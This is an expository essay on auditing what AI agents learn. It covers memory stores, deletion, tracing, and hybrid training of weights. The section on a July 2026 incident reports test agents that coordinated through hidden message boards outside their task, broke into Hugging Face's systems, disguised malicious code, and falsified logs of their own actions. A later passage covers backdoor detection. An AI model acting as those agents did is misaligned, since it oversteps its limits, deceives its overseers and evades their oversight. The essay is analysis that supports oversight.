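A person reading 240 words a minute can read a 300-line file in 15 minutes if the lines average 12 words. Checking every line would take 25 hours if it takes five minutes to find and read the log behind each one.

Many stores are longer. *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents different kinds of memory, had each agent help 50 simulated users with 31 tasks apiece, and reported how much text each store held afterwards. The table gives estimated reading times for these stores and two other texts, assuming 0.75 words per token and six characters per word, including the space.

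| Stored text | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes just before their collapse (18,282 tokens) | 13,700 | 57 minutes |
| A file of 86,000 tokens | 64,500 | 4 hours 29 minutes |
| mem0 (extracted facts), one user | 7,000 | 29 minutes |
| A-Mem (linked notes), one user | 7,800 | 32 minutes |
| Every message word for word, one user | 17,700 | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| Mem-T (entries managed by a trained model), one user | 79,700 | 5 hours 32 minutes |

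A company with 500 users on mem0 would need about 240 hours to read all their stores once.

Ma and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much a reader could learn from such a store. Each simulated user had 31 hidden characteristics, such as a preference for blunt feedback, which came out only indirectly while the agent helped. Afterwards a language model read the whole store and described each characteristic, and another model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1. Three of the four memories averaged 0.61 to 0.62. Preferences about how to be helped were the easiest to recover, at about 0.77, and single past events the hardest, at 0.42 to 0.45. The fourth memory, Mem-T, overflowed the reading model's context and scored 0.13. None of this was visible in the agents' work, because they completed about 99.9 per cent of the tasks even without a memory.

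One of the memories kept every message word for word, so it contained everything the users had revealed. Of the 1,550 characteristics, the reading model still missed 481 for which the users had given enough evidence, according to a model that checked the conversations. The checking model was probably wrong about some of these, since people who reviewed 30 failures of this kind confirmed the evidence in only 22. Even so, the reading model often failed to draw conclusions that a complete record in plain English supported.

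The reader was GPT-5.4 mini, and a person might do better. The experiment also measures what a reader can learn about a user, which is different from predicting what an agent will do.

### Reading only the changes

An auditor who has read the whole file once can afterwards read only what has changed. If the agent adds five lines a week, reading them takes 15 seconds. But if a model rewrites the whole text each time, the list of changes may be as long as the file. Unchanged text also reduces the work for computers. When a model receives ACE's long playbook repeatedly, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of the unchanged text, which Zhang and colleagues found covered 91.8 per cent of the input tokens in one test.

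The auditor also has to trust the lines they approved earlier. If the company raises its limit to $500, line 3 becomes false but won't appear in any list of changes.

A new line can also change what an older one covers. For example, after the note that sales claims are legitimate was added, the instruction never to delay a legitimate claim also covered sales claims. An auditor who reads only the changes doesn't see the older instruction.

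### Tracing a line to its source

Line 3 cites claim 17, and the log of claim 17 contains the rejection. Later lines are harder to trace because the agent writes them after reading other notes. The agent might base "Ask for the code before booking a hotel in Geneva" on line 3 and eight earlier claims but cite only the latest claim.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a check for incomplete citations. The check evaluates a note twice, first against the passages the writing model cited, then against those passages plus up to 12 more that a keyword search finds in the earlier history. If the note has enough support only the second time, it is valid but its citations are incomplete. If it lacks support both times, it may still be true, because the search can miss the relevant passage.

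The software can also record sources without relying on the model's citations. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) compares two rules for doing this, using notes that a small model wrote about long conversations. One rule records the three texts in the model's context whose vectors are closest to the new note's. This list is short, but it sometimes omits a text that the model used. The other rule records everything in the context. Apart from the model's training, nothing else could have influenced the note, so this list is complete, but it is long. Each note had about 25 direct sources on average, and following those back led to 167 original messages, which would take an auditor hours to search.

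### Removing a line and running the task again

To find out whether line 3 matters, the auditor can remove it and repeat a task. They need a test copy of the accounting system, because repeating a real claim could pay the employee twice. They also need many runs, because single runs vary. Suppose the auditor submits Thursday's $210 train ticket 50 times with each of three versions of the file, and counts how often the agent asks for a code:

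| Batch of 10 runs | Line 3 unchanged | Line 3 removed | Line 3 changed to $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 46 of 50 (92%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

Removing the line lowers the rate by 48 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is:

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 50 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 50) = 0.08

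Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of six standard errors. But an auditor who ran each version only once would have had about a 52 per cent probability (0.92 × 0.56) of seeing the agent ask for a code with the line and not without it. The agent still asks in 44 per cent of runs without the line, so part of this behaviour doesn't depend on it.

Testing all 300 lines with 50 runs each would take 15,000 runs and would still miss lines that matter only in combination. Outsiders may also be able to write to the store. A different method, also called *MemAudit* (2026), replays the agent to look for entries they planted. Calls to the language model account for most of the resources it uses.

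### Correcting a line

The last column of the table shows what happens if the company raises its limit and the auditor corrects line 3 to match. An agent that followed the new line would never ask for a code for a $210 ticket, but this one still asks in 28 per cent of runs. That is 16 points lower than with no line. The standard error of the difference is about 9.5 points, so 50 runs of each version aren't enough to show that correcting the line works better than deleting it. About 180 of each would bring the standard error down to 5 points.

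Correcting a line also requires updating any lines that the agent derived from the old version, such as the advice to suggest hotels under $75. According to *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), it is still an open question how reliably memory systems make these updates.

If an agent neglects a correct line, the auditor can try to make the agent use it. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool that lets a developer make a note mandatory for the agent's next turn. This ensures that the note reaches the context, but the agent may still not follow it. A model therefore reviews the exchange in a separate pass and judges whether each note was violated, shaped the work, didn't apply, or had no visible effect. The review can catch violations even when the agent never mentioned the note. But like MemUse, it only observes, so "shaped" is the reviewing model's interpretation.

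### Restoring an older version

If many lines are wrong, the auditor may prefer to restore last month's file, though restoring the notes alone may not be enough. *MemSecBench* (2026), which studies harmful entries in agents' memories and how to repair the damage, tests a version of A-Mem in which adding a note can also change the links and descriptions of the notes most similar to it. Deleting the new note would presumably leave those changes in place. A snapshot in this system covers the notes, the search index, a counter and the records of where entries came from, so restoring it should undo those changes too. It doesn't cover the agent's working files, so anything the agent has copied there remains.

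Restoring an earlier version also removes every good lesson from the past month, and it doesn't recover money the company paid out on bad claims. It requires keeping old versions, which becomes a problem when someone has a legal right to have their data erased.

### Deleting a fact

The ACE paper leaves selective unlearning, the removal of chosen information from the stored text, to future work. Later experiments show that finding and deleting one entry is easier than the rest of the process.

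Suppose an employee files an expense claim for a hotel beside a cancer clinic and later asks the company to erase the claim. By then the agent has written "This employee has treatment every second Tuesday, so expect hotel claims" and used that note to write a monthly summary. Deleting the claim leaves the note and the summary in place. The database may also keep the deleted text in pages it hasn't yet overwritten, and the search index may keep the vector computed from it.

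Ameur and colleagues measured how much survives in each place. They inserted 35 invented secrets, such as the code for an apartment door, into long conversations, and had a model with 1.5 billion weights write summaries and facts from them as usual. Then they deleted the messages containing the secrets and searched the files as a thief would who had stolen everything, including the current encryption keys. They compared ordinary deletion with two kinds of encryption. The table gives the number of secrets they recovered:

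| Where the secret survived | Ordinary deletion | A separate key for each entry | Keys linked to sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word in a readable note | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Word for word in the raw files | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| In search vectors, picked out from 100 candidates | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| As a topic in a derived note | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| In any of these | 35 | 22 | 0 |

Only someone with access to the files can exploit the raw data and vectors. The readable notes matter more for the agent's behaviour, because the agent can retrieve them. A model with 7 billion weights copied 60 of 71 secrets (85%) word for word into its notes, while the small model copied 14 of 35 (40%). Models that take more accurate notes may therefore make deletion harder. Overall, 70 of the 71 secrets survived ordinary deletion.

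The last column shows Linera, Ameur and colleagues' own system. Linera encrypts each note with a key computed from the keys of everything in the model's context when the model wrote the note. Destroying one message's key makes every note derived from that message unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them first. Linera was the only method in the comparison that removed everything, and it doesn't depend on anyone being able to read the notes.

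The price is that Linera also erases notes that have nothing to do with the secret, if the model happened to have the message in its context when it wrote them. If f is the number of original messages behind a note, and users ask to forget a random share p of all messages, the probability that the note survives is about:

(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1 per cent chance of being deleted, a note based on 100 messages has a 37 per cent chance of surviving, and one based on four messages has a 96 per cent chance. In the experiment with the larger model, deleting 1 per cent of messages erased 73 per cent of the notes when the model had written them from whole conversations and earlier summaries, but only 3.8 per cent when it had written them from four messages at a time. With the notes from whole conversations, the quality of answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8 on a scale of 100, then recovered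 to 27.9 once the model had written new notes from the surviving material. This kind of deletion is therefore feasible, but designers have to prepare for it before the agent writes any notes.

Linera can't help if other messages reveal the same fact. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 secrets in conversations averaging 2,893 messages. Each secret could be worked out by combining ordinary remarks elsewhere in the conversation, none of which revealed it alone. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a note about a dinner might name the owner's spouse. After the researchers deleted the message stating the secret and everything derived from it, a model given the surviving evidence could still answer a question about the secret in 85 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the system. A model then chose ten more messages to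 delete from 20 candidates, but 39 to 76 per cent of the secrets were still recoverable, even though deleting three to five well-chosen messages would have been enough for any of them.

Asking the agent would have given a much more reassuring result. In the system that stored and retrieved single messages, the agent's search led it to the secret in only 8 to 11 per cent of cases after the extra deletions, but 41 to 46 per cent of the secrets could still be recovered from the store. An auditor who tests a deletion by asking "What do you know about this?" may therefore be testing only the search. The benchmark is deliberately a hard test of deletion. It gives every secret several independent trails of evidence and supplies the reader with the relevant messages, which a real snooper would have to find. But the sick employee's parking receipts, pharmacy claims and regular absences would form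 the same kind of trail.

### What products let users delete

Users of commercial chatbots generally have less control than the expense agent's auditor. According to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a study of how to erase what such systems remember, ChatGPT lets users delete whole conversations but not single messages. Users can also remove information from the summaries it carries over between conversations, but that information may remain in the chat history. Even if users could delete single messages, the chatbot's later replies might still repeat or imply what they wrote.

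Developers get more tools, but these can keep text after it is deleted. Anthropic's memory for developers keeps permanent versions, so an operator who deletes a line also has to deal with its earlier versions. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, an open-source memory used by other agents, and found that its delete function writes the deleted entry's text into a history table. Someone who checked only the list of current memories would think the text was gone.

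### A record that people read too late

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and agents in these tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to leave messages for each other. The resulting message board served a similar purpose to the expense agent's memory file, since agents wrote down what they had learned and other agents read it and acted on it.

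METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they also had about 1,300 logs of individual agents, including the agents' reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and could then reconstruct how the agents divided the work, which projects led to the attack, and why agents joined in although they recognised that it was outside their task. This is strong evidence that written records help people understand afterwards what a group of agents did.

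The records didn't prevent the attack. Some people at OpenAI had seen messages between agents weeks earlier, but nobody who understood their significance acted in time. According to OpenAI's technical report, around 26 May a team inside the company noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated also found a message board, but they advised that the test didn't have to stop. In early July, OpenAI shut down the software that the agents had misused, though the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise what the agents' messages meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents started a new board the next day. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

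Reading the new board as it grew would have taken a lot of work. The agents produced 70,000 messages and files in five days, which would take 194 hours to read at ten seconds each. Many messages were also hard to understand without their context.

METR's investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and describe these agents as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, which the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of logs, an error that would ruin a comparison of versions. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one attacking agent submitted malicious code with an innocent description, the reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewing agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself a lot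 for the investigators to read.

An auditor who has a model read the logs must trust its honesty as well as its competence. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected them. Agents had also falsified some of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the logs, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. An agent that learns by writing needs permission to write, so the version history and logs should be kept where the agent can't change them.

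## What text-only learning achieves, and what happens when weights change too

Auditing an agent's notes covers what it has learned only if it stores that learning in the notes. Developers will rely on notes alone if agents learn well enough from them, but several groups now train the weights too.

### Games with invented rules

An agent that improves on a familiar task may only be recalling something its model already knew. To avoid this, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 new text games with invented hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. The game describes the situation and lists the permitted actions, the agent picks one, and a program scores the finished episode. Agents, whose weights never change, play ten episodes of each of the five hardest games and five of each of the others.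 They do this in three trials, starting each one without memories.

Four measures describe the results. Suppose an agent's scores over five episodes are 20, 30, 45, 50 and 60:

- Max is the best score, 60.
- Mean is the average score, 41.
- Learning gain is the average of the last two scores minus the average of the first two, 55 − 25 = 30. For games with ten episodes, it compares the last three with the first three.
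- Learning slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to all the scores, here 10 points per episode.

Li and colleagues compared several kinds of memory using the same models:

| What the agent keeps between episodes | Kimi K3, mean | Kimi K3, gain | Claude Opus 5, mean | Claude Opus 5, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of earlier episodes | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
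| Reflexion's lessons | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank's lessons | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| A prompt and a small program that evolve (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Routines taken from successful episodes only | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

Agents without memory didn't improve, and the better memories raised the mean by about 15 points. This is good evidence that agents can learn unfamiliar rules through text alone. Li and colleagues conclude that complete records can work better than lessons distilled from them, because the original evidence remains available when a conclusion is wrong. For example, after one combination of ingredients failed in a game about making gems, EvoTest added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. But complete records have a clear advantage only with Kimi K3, and even there EvoTest has the same mean. With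 Opus 5, EvoTest has the highest mean and ReasoningBank the largest gain.

Opus 5's results also depended on the harness. In OpenCode, a programming harness that lets the model decide when to review earlier feedback or run a calculation, its mean was 53.8 and its gain was 21.3. In Anthropic's Claude Code, its mean was 62.3 and its gain was 27.1. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to developers training their models to work in their own harnesses. If so, part of what looks like better learning from text comes from earlier training of the weights.

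Students played the same games, with 21 to 30 players per game. The best player of each game had an average Max of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. This comparison favours people because the researchers picked the best of more than 20 players by Max, while each agent's figure is an average of three trials. Opus 5.5 had a higher mean score than the best players, at 61.0 compared with 53.5. Players varied their strategies more than agents. After a worse episode, the top three players reached a new personal best in the next one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents.

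In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rule stays the same. This lowered Opus 5's learning slope from 4.10 to 3.51 compared with repeating one situation, and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's much more, from 4.90 to 2.23. Agents that learned slowly sometimes chose a menu position that had worked before, even though the menu had changed.

### Skills that are hard to write down

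In another game, the player assigns hotel guests to rooms without breaking taboos. Opus 5 stated the taboos correctly, but it gave the rooms away one by one until a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. In the next episode, it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options. That lesson is easy to write down, but a note such as "Plan ahead" wouldn't supply the general ability to foresee such problems, which is harder to put into words.

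The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people can't fully put into words. A cyclist, for example, can't write instructions that would let a beginner ride at once. For an agent, tacit skills might include planning, recognising when a strategy has stopped working, and judging which notes to trust.

*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares reading advice with practising it. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, completed 39 per cent of ALFWorld's household tasks alone and 68 per cent with a written skill (a file of instructions) in its context. After training on its own successful attempts made with the skill, it completed 84 per cent without the text. Reinforcement learning without the skill raised this to 92 per cent. Training evidently taught the model something it didn't get from reading the advice.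 A larger model might have got more from the text, so the gap could be smaller for the strongest agents.

### Training a model to use its notes

*Learning in a world of notes* (2026), by the AI memory company Engram, describes a hybrid that keeps the notes and trains the model to read them well. A separate agent wrote notes on three collections of documents: the files of an invented law firm, the data of an invented office-supplies business, and Engram's own internal workspace. Engram then trained LoRA add-ons for two open models with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that GEPA's researchers had compared with prompt search. Training rewarded correct answers and penalized cost, while the notes and the prompt stayed fixed.

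Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same models with the same notes before training. Engram also reports that the trained models beat leading models that had the notes, and that training cost roughly 5 to 30 per cent as much as building the notes. Engram produced these results itself, using its own notes and, in part, its own documents. The law-firm test had 125 questions, so at an accuracy of 75 per cent each score has a standard error of about 4 points. Luck could explain part of a 7-point gain on that test, but not a 20-point gain.

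After this training, the facts are still in the notes, but the add-on stores how the model has learned to use them. For example, the model may have learned to check the original document whenever a note looks old, and the notes don't record that habit. The notes are therefore no longer a complete record of what the system has learned, though each note is as readable and traceable as before.

Training could also have put facts from the notes into the weights, which would make the notes harder to correct. Engram provides some evidence against this. A model trained on an early version of the notes still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits, which suggests it had learned general strategies. But an average score can stay high even if the model retains a few outdated facts. To check a particular fact, an auditor would have to remove it from the notes and the source documents and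 then test whether the model still acts on it.

### Citing instructions that are no longer there

Liu and colleagues study a more radical hybrid, in which developers move a skill from text into the weights. The model first attempts tasks with the skill in its context. Developers keep the successful attempts, delete the skill from the input, and train the model to produce the same reasoning and actions without it. This saves space in the context, but the reasoning in those attempts often refers to the skill, so the model learns to cite a text it can't see. Liu and colleagues call this problem context misalignment.

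To measure it, they had another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, check every sentence of the agent's reasoning. "According to the provided guide, I should open the container" counts if there is no guide in the context, while "I should open the container" is an ordinary plan and doesn't count. Two separate calls judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. People agreed with 255 of the 260 positive findings they reviewed. A second model rechecked 1,245 attempts that had passed as clean, and people confirmed five missed cases.

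The table gives the percentage of attempts with at least one such reference. In the rows marked "masked", the researchers excluded sentences containing these references from what the model learned to produce.

| Model and stage | ALFWorld | WebShop | ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, training examples | 34.0 | 64.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after training | 16.1 | 46.0 | 15.8 |
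| Qwen3.5-4B, after training, masked | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, training examples | 40.3 | 18.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 33.9 | 12.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training, masked | 1.8 | 1.0 | 10.3 |

These figures come from training all the weights. With a LoRA add-on instead, the rate for the smaller model on WebShop reached 79.8 per cent. Telling the model not to mention the skill made the problem worse, partly because the model began mentioning that instruction. At least 69 per cent of the problem remained after later reinforcement learning, because the training rewarded success whether or not the cited source existed.

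Suppose a company trained the expense agent this way and then emptied its file. The agent might write, "According to the notes, claims above $75 need a code," and an auditor would find no such note. If the company then raised the limit to $500 in a new file, the agent might follow the new line or keep applying the $75 limit it learned in training. The old rule is now in the weights, so deleting the original line doesn't change the agent's behavior. Causal dependence and correctability therefore fail along with completeness.

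Masking solves the problem Liu and colleagues set out to solve, with no measurable loss of success, but it removes a clue that could help an auditor. Although the reference to a missing skill was false about the current context, it hinted at where the behaviour came from. A masked model behaves the same way for the same historical reason, without mentioning the skill.

### Self-written training data

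SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), has a language model write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. SEAL trains a copy of the model on this text, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write more self-edits like those that led to better answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 33.5 per cent of the questions after training on the passages themselves and 47.0 per cent after training on SEAL's self-edits. However, as the model trained on more passages, it gradually forgot earlier ones.

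A developer can keep the self-edits, and anyone can read them and trace each to its passage. But they only record what went into training. The learned state is in the weights, and deleting a self-edit afterwards doesn't change it, so completeness, causal dependence and correctability fail here too. SEAL also selects self-edits by how well the model scores after training on them, so, like GEPA's prompts, they can help for reasons a reader wouldn't see.

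### Memory that changes during use

Some designs skip the text altogether. Titans, a design that Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google published at the end of 2024, gives a language model a small extra network as its long-term memory. This network's weights keep changing while the model reads. For each token, the system computes a key and a value, and adjusts the memory M so that the key will call up the value. Leaving out a term that carries over part of earlier updates, the rule is:

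M ← (1 − α)M − η∇ℓ, where ℓ = (M·k − v)²

Here k is the key, v the value, η the step size, and α the share of the old memory that fades. Suppose the memory is a single number, 0.5, and should map the key 2 to the value 3. It currently gives 0.5 · 2 = 1, so the gradient is 2 · 2 · (1 − 3) = −8. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the new memory is 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.05 · 8 = 0.85. The key now gives 1.7, which is closer to 3. Surprising input changes the memory more because a larger error produces a larger gradient.

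Hope, from *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea with several memory blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks adapt to the current text, while slow ones store information that should last.

None of the five claims holds for this kind of memory. It has no entries to read, and each update changes the same numbers that store everything else, so an engineer can't trace or delete a single lesson. They can wipe the memory or restore an earlier snapshot. Khashabi and colleagues' results suggest that translating its vectors into words would be an unreliable way to audit it.

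### Completeness under mixed training

| Method | Where the new learning is | Claims that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training to use notes | Facts in the notes, habits in the weights | Completeness, and correctability for any fact the weights also hold |
| Moving a skill into the weights | Weights | Completeness, causal dependence and correctability, and traceability when the model cites a missing text |
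| SEAL | Weights, with the self-edits as a record | Completeness, causal dependence and correctability |
| Titans and Hope | Numbers that change during use | All five |

The notes are incomplete in every row, and a reader can't tell this from the notes alone, because a file that holds nine tenths of what an agent has learned looks just like one that holds everything. An auditor can check for missing content by running the agent with an empty file before and after training. Suppose the expense agent without line 3 asked for a code in 44 per cent of runs before training and 80 per cent afterwards. The additional 36 points come from something it learned outside the file.

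A model upgrade can have the same effect in an agent that seems to learn only in text. If the company lets its provider train the next model on the agent's logs, the new model's weights may encode the $75 rule before it reads any notes. If an operator then deleted line 3, the rule would remain in the weights.

### What language models can read from weights

The usual argument for learning in text is that people can read notes but not weights. Researchers have begun to test whether weights are unreadable by having language models describe what a network has learned.

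An auditor of a hybrid most needs to know what a round of training changed. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for finding this out, called Diff Interpretation Tuning. The researchers made thousands of altered copies of a model, each trained to favour a particular topic only after a secret code. They then trained an add-on that makes an altered copy name its own topic. On 100 new copies, answers with the add-on scored 4.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.21 when the copies were asked directly. The method worked on models with billions of weights. However, an add-on trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa, so an auditor would need to know in advance what kind of change to look for.

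Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read raw weights and answer questions about them. Although its training included no backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), it rated a network with a standard backdoor as more suspicious than a clean one in 93 per cent of random pairs, and in 81 per cent when the backdoors were more varied. These networks had only about 2,000 weights. At the setting that caught 94 per cent of standard backdoors, it also flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than one in 20 flagged networks would have one.

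In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could read and edit weights without special training. According to the news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Astra found the cause of repetitive reasoning in a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and changed 0.016 per cent of its weights. Qwen's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Before the edit, 93 per cent of its answers had hit the length limit, so Astra had repaired a fault rather than added mathematical knowledge. The same approach did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck repeating itself.

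A correct description doesn't prove that a model has understood the weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and no tools. Opus 5.5 recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of animals and vehicles, but it also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Opus 5.5 still found the two groups in their new positions. It then assigned class names by the familiar order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. Most of these results come from single runs.

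Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, compared reading a network's weights with running calculations on the network. They trained small networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage, and planted a relationship in some of them, such as a risk that rises only above a certain laboratory value. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. With a tool to run calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It did equally well when the tool hid the weights and returned only predictions.

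The useful ability was therefore designing experiments on the network, much as an auditor designs experiments to test a line of an agent's notes. Scale also limits this result, since one of the models Engram trained has 27 billion weights, about 700,000 times as many as Liu and Yang's largest network.

The clearest remaining advantage of text over weights is that it is easier to correct. Liu and Yang asked Astra to change a network of 209 weights so that the predicted risk for one group of patients rose by 1.6 units and everyone else's stayed the same. With the calculation tool, Astra raised the group's predicted risk by about 1.5 units but also shifted other patients' by about 0.2 on average. Editing a line of text can have side effects too, but an operator can restore the old line without changing the other lines.

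### The case for each approach

Engram argues for hybrids on the grounds that a trained model answers more accurately from the same notes and needs fewer tokens per question. Liu and colleagues want agents that don't have to load a skill for every task, and their training took about an hour and a quarter. The argument from tacit skill supports both. An agent that has to judge when a note is out of date may learn more from practice with rewards than from another note about checking dates.

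Xu and colleagues (VeriPhy) and Zhang and colleagues (ACE) favour keeping what an agent learns in readable text that a person can correct. Learning through text can also be more efficient, as GEPA's comparison with reinforcement learning suggests for a few thousand attempts. Text moves to a new model more easily than a LoRA add-on, which fits only the model it was made for. Li and colleagues suggest improving text memory by linking each rule to the interactions it came from, so that an agent can return to the evidence.

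The arguments mostly concern different things a system might learn. The $75 limit is a fact that may change next month, so training it into the weights gains little and makes it harder to correct. Good judgement about notes changes slowly and is hard to write down, so training it into the weights may be worthwhile even though the text becomes a less complete record of what the system has learned. Keeping the two apart is difficult because reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whether the model looked up the limit or remembered it. Changing the facts between training tasks would help, since a model that relied on memory would then often be wrong.

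*QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* (Eric Drexler, 2021) proposes a form of storage between language and vectors. Its "quasilinguistic neural representations" keep sentence structure, with explicit links between parts, but use vectors in place of words. A vector for "large claim" could capture finer distinctions than the phrase does. An operator could still find the statement that links large claims to approval codes, see where it came from and delete it. They would have to test the vector on examples to learn exactly which claims it covers.
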